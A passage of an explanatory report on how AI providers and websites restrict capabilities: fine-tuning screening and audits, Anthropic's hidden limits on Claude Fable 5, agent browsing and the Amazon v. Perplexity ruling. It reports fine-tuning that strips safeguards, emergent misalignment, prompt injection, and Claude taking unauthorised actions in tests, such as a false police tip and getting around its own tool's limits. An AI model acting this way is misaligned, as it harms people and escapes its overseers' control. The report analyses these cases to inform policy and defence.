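| Use | Sends requests | Monitor the requests and answers, or close the account |

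Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and checks at two of these points. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, which stops the job if it finds too much. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model, and the customer can use the model only if its rate of harmful answers is below a threshold. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a rejected job.

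### How further training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes by accident. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises 2023 experiments by a team from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public API, and on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Training on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a wide range of harmful requests. The examples did not cover most of those requests, so the team concluded that training had removed a general restraint rather than taught the model new skills. Training on popular, harmless datasets also weakened both models' safeguards, though by less.

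An honest customer can therefore make a model less safe without knowing it. For example, a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts has no reason to check whether the model will still refuse to write malware.

The brief argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones, and that policymakers should worry less about the distinction. The evidence supports this on how easily safeguards can be removed. But the host of a closed model can still cut customers off afterwards if it monitors their use.

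### Four choices for the provider

Companies that worry about misuse can close the service, limit it to vetted customers, screen the data or audit the finished model.

| Choice | Whom it stops | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Close the service | Everyone | Every customer with a specialised need |
| Admit vetted customers only | Strangers, and anyone with a bad record | Students, small firms and independent researchers |
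| Screen the training data | Careless or openly harmful uploads | People whose honest work involves unpleasant material |
| Audit the finished model | Some of those who pass the screen | Customers whom the audit wrongly flags |

Closing the service is capability-agnostic. Auditing is the closest of the four to a capability-based rule, because the decision depends on how the particular model behaves in testing.

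Screening takes few resources, but it does not reveal why someone wants the material. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after the scan rejected her organisation's data for violence. The organisation was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and said it needed the flagged examples. Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover training. People who build tools to detect violent material are the most likely to run into such a filter.

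Testing the finished model produces false alarms too. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer described training a model to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. OpenAI's safety test rejected the model. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed as well. According to a reply, OpenAI had changed its system to prevent a recurrence. Without an earlier job to rerun, the customer might have blamed the data.

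Researchers have also shown that harmful fine-tuning can pass both kinds of check.

#### An automated auditor

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a more thorough inspection. The researchers gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The auditor could read the examples, question both models and compare their answers, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, and write short programs. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10.

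The researchers made thirteen fine-tuned versions of GPT models through OpenAI's own API, eight harmful and five harmless. They chose harmful models that ordinary moderation of the training data had missed. They audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools they tested, running more than 1,400 audits in total.

With all the tools, the auditor detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful cases (90 of 160 audits) when the alarm was set to go off in 1 per cent of audits of harmless models. At the same setting, an auditor that could only read the training data detected 23.1 per cent, and one that could only run the standard test detected 19.4 per cent.

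The headline figure is fragile because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models under each combination, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. When they allowed no false alarms, detection by the same auditor fell to 6.2 per cent, or about ten audits, though an auditor with fewer tools still reached 45.3 per cent. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because harmless training can accidentally weaken safeguards and the researchers think the auditor sometimes noticed this. They also tested the auditor only on hard cases, whereas a company would also receive cruder attempts that the data screen would stop first.

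When few customers are hostile, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a company handles 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are hostile. An auditor with these rates would flag about 11 of the hostile jobs and about 100 of the honest ones, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. Automatic bans on that basis would be unfair. A much better use of the auditor is to choose jobs for staff to review, since 111 jobs are few enough to examine by hand.

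Egler and her co-authors explain in a footnote that they used Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on another Anthropic model, Opus 4, made it refuse to handle some of the material. Safeguards meant to prevent misuse therefore limited their choice of tools for detecting it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI used to promote fine-tuning. In a 2025 report for businesses, quoted by the software company Tessl, it compared a standard GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to "the tailored option". A year later it began to close its fine-tuning service.

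On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining self-serve customers.

Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep a retired model for longer by buying dedicated capacity. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but by then customers will have no self-serve way to fine-tune its models.

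The notice gives no reason for the decision. Tessl reports that an email to developers referred to OpenAI's newest models, and interprets this to mean that better models need less fine-tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

The timetable would make little sense as a safety measure, because OpenAI kept the service open longest for the customers who used it most, whatever they used it for. A regular customer with bad intentions would have kept access until January, while an academic who had fine-tuned a model for a published paper and then stopped would have lost it in July.

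The episode still helps estimate what lawful customers would lose if access were closed for safety reasons, since they lose the same things whatever the motive. One customer, posting in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and had found that careful prompts, even with relevant documents added, did not keep a character's personality consistent. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, feared that the money and computing spent on a model would be wasted. Two forum posts do not show how common these problems are, and people who were content to switch had no reason to post.

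#### Where customers could go

Nobody seems to have published figures on where OpenAI's fine-tuning customers went. Microsoft was one possible destination. In February, before OpenAI's announcement, the Microsoft blogger davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of the two models and that Microsoft would keep letting them train new ones. But the extension was for current customers, so it did little for an organisation that OpenAI turned away in May.

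Customers can also move to an open-weight model and train it on their own or rented machines. They keep their copy permanently, but they have to do the engineering themselves, and nobody screens the data or tests the result unless they do.

If a company closes its fine-tuning service to prevent harm, a hostile customer loses little, because they can download an open model and easily strip its safeguards. The company, meanwhile, can no longer see what that customer is doing. In the formula for harm averted, d would be high for any purpose that an open model serves equally well. It would be low only where the closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can, so the main consideration is the gap between closed and open models, recently about four to six months. Screening and auditing drive away fewer people because honest customers can stay.

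### Research that needed the access

Fine-tuning APIs let outsiders run experiments on models whose weights they cannot obtain. In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The work later appeared in *Nature*. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a fixed set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

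The team called this emergent misalignment. They also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on insecure code did not have this effect when the data presented the code as educational, and Egler and her co-authors later used that version as one of their five harmless cases. This suggests that a model learns something about the purpose of its examples as well as their content, but researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Other explanations are that training strengthens a latent "persona", or that the effect comes from the training process itself.

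The discovery matters for accidental harm because companies had assumed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic would have only narrow effects. Anyone checking a model after fine-tuning now has to test well beyond the subject of the training data.

#### Later tests on open models

Other teams soon produced the effect with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and even data that looked harmless. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared these results under one procedure. They trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these barely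 changed.

Their score runs from 0 (training made the model no worse) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). Selected averages show how much models differ.

| Model | Average score | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

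Size did not predict the score. Ministral's result may partly reflect lost ability, since a model that has become worse at answering can appear worse behaved. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may reflect the training method, which reached only part of that model's unusual architecture, so it does not prove that the model is immune. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other language models to judge the answers.

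The original training method did not transfer well to the open models. After training on insecure code, they averaged zero misaligned answers on the eight questions that Betley's team had made standard. They had still become more prone to discrimination, by 0.18 on the same scale, but the eight questions did not detect this. Different training settings might explain some of the gap from GPT-4o's 20 per cent. But a team with only these open models, this dataset and the eight questions could have concluded that the training had not caused misalignment.

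This variation is a good argument for access to closed models. If results vary this much between models of similar size, a finding on Llama is weak evidence about GPT or Claude, and outsiders who want to know how a closed model responds to training have to train it. Egler's team relied on the same access, making all thirteen of its test models through OpenAI's API. After January, outside researchers will not be able to repeat either experiment on OpenAI's newer models through the self-serve route.

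Open weights let researchers inspect weight changes that a fine-tuning API hides. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which tests how robust emergent misalignment is, put Qwen2.5-14B through three consecutive rounds of training and compared the weight changes from one checkpoint to the next. The drawback is the cost of computing. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately trained misbehaving models to experiment on. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but could afford only one run at 70 billion. A university can use a provider that charges by the job without owning the machines, so closing such a service most affects the groups with the least equipment.

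### Anthropic's limits on help with building models

People also use AI models to help build other models. Anthropic restricted this use when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company had begun to visibly block or redirect requests about hacking and biology, but it used a hidden method for requests about developing frontier language models.

The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the original wording of the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with Fable 5. The limits on Fable 5 covered tasks such as designing AI chips and writing the software that spreads training across many machines. The model would still answer, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or apply a light form of fine-tuning. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per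 cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The reason given in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is that the company feared speeding up other developers who were building systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

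#### The objections

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) argued against hidden limits on practical grounds. He runs a small travel app and trains his own models to rank its search results. When Claude gives him bad advice on this work, he can no longer tell whether the model is confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden limit applied. He also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around frontier development, since ordinary software companies now train models too.

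The problem is worse for scientists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fear that the limits would hinder academics who measure the model's abilities or do AI research in the public interest. A researcher who gets a refusal loses some time, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may publish a wrong measurement, and nobody else could find the error.

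Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected further reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, objected that the limits would affect people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic described narrower limits and said most AI research would be unaffected, but outsiders could not verify this because the limits were hidden.

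Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, was among the angriest critics, yet in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* went further in the company's defence, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate competitive and safety reasons not to help others build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limits. Most of the dispute was about secrecy, but Howard's objection applies even if the limits are visible.

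#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune, and Maxwell Zeff of WIRED reported a nearly identical statement. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice each time. Anthropic corrected the system card on 11 June.

The company's developer account, which Willison also quotes, explained why it had preferred secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with few false alarms. That reasoning is sound as engineering, but it also means that openness had a drawback. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new filters. Researchers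 could now trust the answers they received, but they would also get more refusals.

It is unknown whether the limits slowed anyone down. Anthropic has published no figures on it, and the developers it worried about could use their own models, another company's, or Opus 4.8. The limits can therefore deny them only Fable 5's advantage over the next-best assistant, an advantage that shrinks as rivals release new models. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn put it at 10 to 20 points when she described the model's performance to Fortune.

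The limits were still in force in the autumn, for both Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the restricted tasks as a "narrow set" that includes distributed training, chip design and some low-level programming for non-standard chips. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that the user only wanted summarised can trigger them. Security professionals can apply for verification that eases the hacking filters on Opus models, and Anthropic says it is considering wider access for researchers in cyberdefence and biology. Its help page mentions no such route for people who study how models are trained. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even when the model has produced no answer, to discourage coordinated attempts to defeat the filters, and says the category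 has one of its lowest false-alarm rates.

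## Restricting web browsing by AI agents

A company that hosts a model also decides whether the model can open web pages and act on them. An AI agent browses in a loop in which software sends the model a page's text or a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as a click, and the software carries it out and returns the result. If the user has logged in to a shop or a bank, the agent can do almost anything there that the user can.

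Developers can turn off or limit an agent's web browsing, and websites can refuse to serve agents. A website's owner can also ask a court to bar a company's agents from the site.

### What can go wrong

A web page can contain instructions meant for the agent, such as an order to forward the user's latest emails, perhaps in white text on a white background. The model receives the user's request and the page together and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the page's. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection. The site's owner may not be responsible, since anyone who can post a product review can plant the text.

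An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement, such as buying the wrong item or submitting a form it should have left blank. When people give an agent their passwords, account takeover becomes easier, because a thief who hijacks the agent or breaks into its company's systems gets access to the accounts too. Agents can also give readers articles that publishers sell by subscription.

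Different people bear these harms. The user loses money to a hijacked agent, the publisher loses a sale, and a stranger may have to deal with a false form. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports Cloudflare's view that site owners bear almost all of the burden, because they can see the agent but not the person behind it. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling such traffic, so it has a commercial interest in promoting this view.

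### ChatGPT loses its browser, 2023

OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers a test version of web browsing in May 2023. Some soon found that it would print paywalled articles on request. OpenAI acknowledged that the tool might reproduce a page's full text when a user asked for it, and removed browsing on 3 July. Its announcement said it did so to "do right by content owners" (quoted in Digital Trends, *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw*).

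Removing Browse with Bing from ChatGPT was a capability-agnostic restriction. It stopped subscribers from using ChatGPT to read free pages as well as paid ones, and left them with a model whose training data ended in September 2021. A narrower fix already existed. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* quotes the head of Microsoft's Bing as saying that Bing's own chatbot kept subscription articles out of its answers if the publisher had marked them as paid.

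ChatGPT's browsing tool returned after about twelve weeks. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023), OpenAI had made the tool follow robots.txt and identify itself, so that sites could control its visits. This gave publishers more power than they needed to solve the original problem, because a robots.txt rule applies whether or not the user has paid to read the page. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the internet again* found that ChatGPT could no longer read current news from the New York Times, so even subscribers to the paper would have lost access to it through ChatGPT.

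Many sites were blocking OpenAI by then, mainly because of AI training. Rappler, a news site, cites an August 2023 estimate that about a fifth of the world's top 1,000 websites had blocked OpenAI's crawler. Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change* notes that far more sites blocked GPTBot, the training crawler, than ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for individual users. Site owners who understood the difference could block the training crawler and still let ChatGPT fetch pages for users. OpenAI now also lets sites control its search crawler separately.

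OpenAI could fix this fault because its tool was only passing on text that it should have withheld. Agents that can try several ways to reach a goal are harder to restrict.

### Anthropic's tests without the live web

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind an access token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than earlier ones in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests.

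In one case, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the message as spam, and that officers did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

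Anthropic briefed the White House, began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the suspension. The suspension does not apply to customers, who can still send Claude to real websites.

A capability-agnostic restriction is easier to defend here than in most of the other AI cases. A rule that applied only to Anthropic's most capable models would have missed the false police tip, since filling in a form takes little skill. Most of the lawful users who lose access are Anthropic's own staff, and the company can reverse the decision at any time.

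#### What an offline test can miss

Testers can run many browsing tests on copies of websites. A copied form records that a model pressed "send" as reliably as a real one, but no one receives the message. Testers can plant hostile instructions in a copied page and count how often the model obeys them. They can also give every model the same pages, which they cannot do on the live web because it changes from hour to hour.

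However, copies contain only what somebody thought to include. The designer of a set of practice websites probably would not have added a tip line for unsolved murders. Choosing real pages at random exposed the problem, and a fixed collection would produce fewer such surprises. A copy also would not show how a site's defences respond to an agent, or how long its owner takes to notice something wrong. The police never noticed, which helps in estimating the likely effect of customers' agents.

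The other difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation. Anthropic edited the record of one of the more serious incidents to make it clearer that the model was dealing with real systems. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone. This suggests that bad behaviour in a simulation is worth taking seriously. But the evidence comes from a single transcript of a hacking exercise, and it doesn't show whether a model that behaves well offline will also do so on the live web.

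That requires tests with real access. The UK's AI Security Institute ran such tests and saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The result shows why live testing is informative and why a company might want to stop doing it.

Anthropic has also built a narrower safeguard, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier watches for a model unexpectedly getting internet access or trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar check could let evaluators keep live web access and stop the model just before it submits anything. This check would have to recognise a harmful act over a permitted connection, which is harder than noticing a connection that should not exist. The same document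 reports that models had exploited several faults in the set-up of Anthropic's sealed environments, so the company also has to verify that its offline tests are offline.

### The website blocks of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, many people tried personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots and found that well-known sites blocked the agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report from The Verge on the blocks. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, adds some companies' explanations.

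| Company | What it restricts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents using customers' accounts | Security, especially of payments |
| Charles Schwab | Agents using customers' accounts | Security |
| Amazon | Muse, and reportedly Grok, Dots and Instinct's agent | Breach of its site policies |
| Yelp | Agents that have not paid | It admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme |
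| Delta Air Lines | Booking by outside agents | It has no connection for them |
| eBay | Unauthorised agents that buy for users | Its rules forbid them |

Users also reported trouble at Cars.com and Amtrak, but neither company had confirmed a block. The Verge described Delta as preventing agents from booking, but Delta told TechCrunch only that it offered no way for outside agents to book. It did not confirm that it was blocking any particular agent.

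#### Security or business

JPMorgan gave the most specific security argument. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents log in with shared credentials and read the screen to move money. He called these methods unsafe and warned that customers who hand over their login details could be liable for what an agent does. Mistakes are also more serious in banking than in grocery shopping, since a mistaken transfer can empty an account. Barnum objected to the method of access, so a bank that shared his concern could offer agents a limited key that showed balances but could not send payments. A bank that refused even that would have a weaker security argument.

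Yelp's reason is commercial, since paying for a licence does not make an agent safer. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that many companies block agents because they spent years building direct relationships with customers and do not want another firm to answer those customers' questions, keep their data and take part of the profit. He adds that blocking is cheap and gives a company time to decide what it wants.

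Amazon's motives are harder to separate. It says that outside agents endanger customers' data, but it also earns money from adverts shown to people browsing its pages, and an agent that goes straight to one product bypasses those adverts. Amazon doesn't object to automated shopping in general, since its own Buy for Me feature purchases other brands' goods on those brands' sites. It could fairly reply that it knows how its own tool works and cannot inspect Meta's.

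These blocks affect legitimate agents more than criminals. A thief with a stolen password has no reason to use a shopping assistant that identifies itself, and banks had to stop automated fraud long before anyone sold such assistants. Blocking named agents does reduce the risk that honest customers will share their passwords too freely. No bank or retailer appears to have published figures showing how much fraud its block prevented or how many customers the block drove away.

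Meta responded that blocking a customer's agent amounts to turning away the customer. It made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others to let Muse shop there, and Shopify opened its network of online shops to AI agents. Much of the shopping that Amazon blocks could therefore move to other sellers, which would hurt Amazon but not the shopper, unless Amazon was the only seller or had the best price. A JPMorgan customer has fewer alternatives, because few people change banks just to use an AI agent.

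#### Agents stopped by mistake

Walmart's website blocked Muse even though Walmart had agreed to admit the agent. The company said it had not designed the checks to block Muse. They were part of its ordinary bot protection, which asks visitors to prove that they are human, something an agent cannot honestly do. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaken detection, security and deliberate refusal as the usual causes of such blocks.

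A user whose agent fails on Amtrak's site cannot tell whether Amtrak blocks agents on purpose or by accident, so lists of blocked sites based on users' complaints probably overstate how many companies have chosen to refuse agents. Neely also expects stricter checks to annoy people who browse for themselves.

### Letting agents identify themselves

Both problems would shrink if an agent could prove who operates it. Any program can use the name Muse, just as impostors have long used the name Googlebot, so sites need a credential that an impostor cannot copy.

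Website operators also need to know something about the person behind the agent. If thousands of customers use the same service and one of them floods a shop with fake orders, a shop that sees only the service's name has to tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses the service. Rijo reports that sites can now act against a single account using a "Hashed User ID". A hash is a code computed from an identifier that is hard to turn back into the original. The shop would see the same code each time that customer's agent visited, and could block it without learning the customer's name.

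The code is only as reliable as the company that issues it, and an abusive user can open a new account. It would also let a site recognise repeat visitors, which some customers may not want. It would not help sites detect prompt injection, since a hijacked agent would still present its owner's genuine code.

A new coalition is bringing the issue of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to Rijo, the coalition's members had not been named in early November, so it is hard to judge whether the large agent companies and the sites that block them would adopt any resulting standard.

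Identification could also make it easier for sites to block agents for commercial reasons. If every assistant had to prove its origin, Amazon could reliably refuse a rival's. Developers whose agents are likely to be refused therefore have a reason to stay anonymous, which gives sites a reason to treat all unknown software as hostile. An identification standard would work better if sites promised something in return, such as admitting identified agents that keep to stated limits.

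### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, before most of these blocks began, Amazon sued Perplexity, the AI search company that Reddit has also sued, over the Assistant, an agent built into Perplexity's Comet browser. Customers could ask the Assistant to find and buy things while they were logged in to Amazon. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling.

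Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In the hiQ case, which concerned public pages, the Ninth Circuit had suggested that a company wanting the Act's protection should require something like a password. Amazon did require passwords, but the people using Perplexity's agent had valid ones and had chosen to let the agent into their accounts. The question was whether their permission was enough when Amazon, which owned the computers, objected.

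#### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon. She followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that had kept using its customers' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon had likewise demanded by letter that Perplexity stop, and she found "strong evidence" that continuing was unlawful, even with the customers' permission. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal.

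In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) called her decision "a shockingly poor effort to grapple with CFAA applicability". The Knight First Amendment Institute and two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). They were concerned that if a site's objection overrides its customer's permission, a company could use an anti-hacking law against any program it dislikes that helps people use their own accounts.

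#### Why the appeals court lifted it

On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction, for reasons set out in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. A company suing under the Act must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel stopped at the first requirement. It held that access means "entering a computer system itself", that the Act applies to people who do this, not to the software they use, and that here "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

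The judges based their decision on the Assistant's technical design. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, which the customer's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Power Ventures had lost because its systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The judges also thought that the Assistant depended on its user, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their remark that it "cannot operate wholly independently".

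The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The judges considered this harm abstract, and they were not convinced by Amazon's security concerns. The ruling therefore gives some support to the view that Amazon's motive was largely commercial, though only on the evidence available at an early stage.

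#### How far the ruling goes

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the Act. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), written for retailers, calls it an early and influential guide, though the ruling's reach is still limited.

The panel judged only how likely Amazon was to win, and the case went back to the trial court, where it was still open in November. The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke a contract or interfered with its property. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling depends on the facts of this case. The result might differ for an agent that acts more independently, or whose developer's servers contact the shop directly.

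This last limit is awkward because a shop faces the same risks from a purchase whether the agent works through the customer's laptop or runs on its developer's computers. The developer can rely on this ruling only in the first case. Developers now have a legal reason to route agents through customers' machines, where a hijacked agent may be able to reach more of the customer's private data.

The court's reasoning also fits best when the agent follows the customer's instructions. If hidden text on a page made the Assistant buy something nobody had asked for, it would be odd to say that the customer had entered Amazon's system to buy it. The case before the panel did not involve that situation.

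The ruling does not require websites to admit agents. Amazon was free to use technical blocks, and by September it was blocking Muse.

### Narrower limits than a cut-off

Developers and websites have several options short of a total cut-off, and can combine them.

| Limit | What it mainly prevents | What still gets through | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No browsing | All harm by that agent | The same task by another agent or by hand | Everything the agent did online |
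| Approved sites only | Visits to hostile sites | Hostile text in reviews on approved sites | Small and unfamiliar sites |
| Read-only access | Purchases and submitted forms | Paywalled text, and leaks of private data | Any task that ends with a form |
| Human confirmation of payments | Unwanted purchases | Other submissions, and careless approvals | A little time on each order |
| Agent identification | Impostors, and repeat abuse by one account | Hijacked agents, and agents that don't take part | Some privacy |

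Anthropic's October cases can be used to test these limits. Read-only access would have stopped the false police tip, but requiring confirmation for payments would not have, because the agent paid for nothing. Neither limit would reliably have kept Claude away from data that required a fee, since obtaining data is a kind of reading. A list of approved sites would have prevented many of the cases but would also have ruled out an evaluation on randomly chosen pages. Because Claude got around limits in its own fetching tool, a developer cannot rely on a rule written into the tool and has to enforce the list at the network level.

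Read-only access also gives limited protection against prompt injection. An agent can leak private data just by opening a page on an attacker's site, because the web address it requests can contain that data. Combining read-only access with a list of approved sites prevents most of these leaks.

Human confirmation depends on people paying attention, but it can prevent more errors than a ban even if they miss some. In a hypothetical shop, agents place 10,000 orders a month, 50 of them unwanted. If the shop bans agents, customers place all 10,000 orders by hand and make 20 mistakes, so the ban prevents 30 unwanted orders. If customers instead used a confirmation screen and caught 40 of the agents' 50 errors, 10 unwanted orders would remain. The screen prevents more unwanted orders than the ban if customers catch more than 60 per cent of the agents' errors.

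Agents pose a greater risk at a bank than at a shop, because one stolen balance can do more harm than thousands of orders for the wrong shoe size. A customer who has approved many harmless payments may also approve the next one without reading it. A bank might sensibly let agents view balances, require the customer to confirm payments to previous recipients, and block payments to new ones. To enforce these limits, it would still need to distinguish the agent from the customer, which it cannot do while both log in with the same password.

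## Image generators and sexual deepfakes

Kapoor and colleagues found that using open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent poses considerable marginal risk. Such pictures are one type of deepfake, a synthetic picture or recording of an identifiable person that looks real. Offenders use the same software to make images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in Britain even when they are entirely computer-generated.

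Companies and governments have tried to stop both kinds of image with rules that vary widely in breadth. Some limit a general product for all its users, and others punish only the person who publishes a particular picture. Because these rules all address the same harm, it is easier to see which legitimate uses a broad rule blocks and which harmful images a narrow one misses.

### From general model to undressing app

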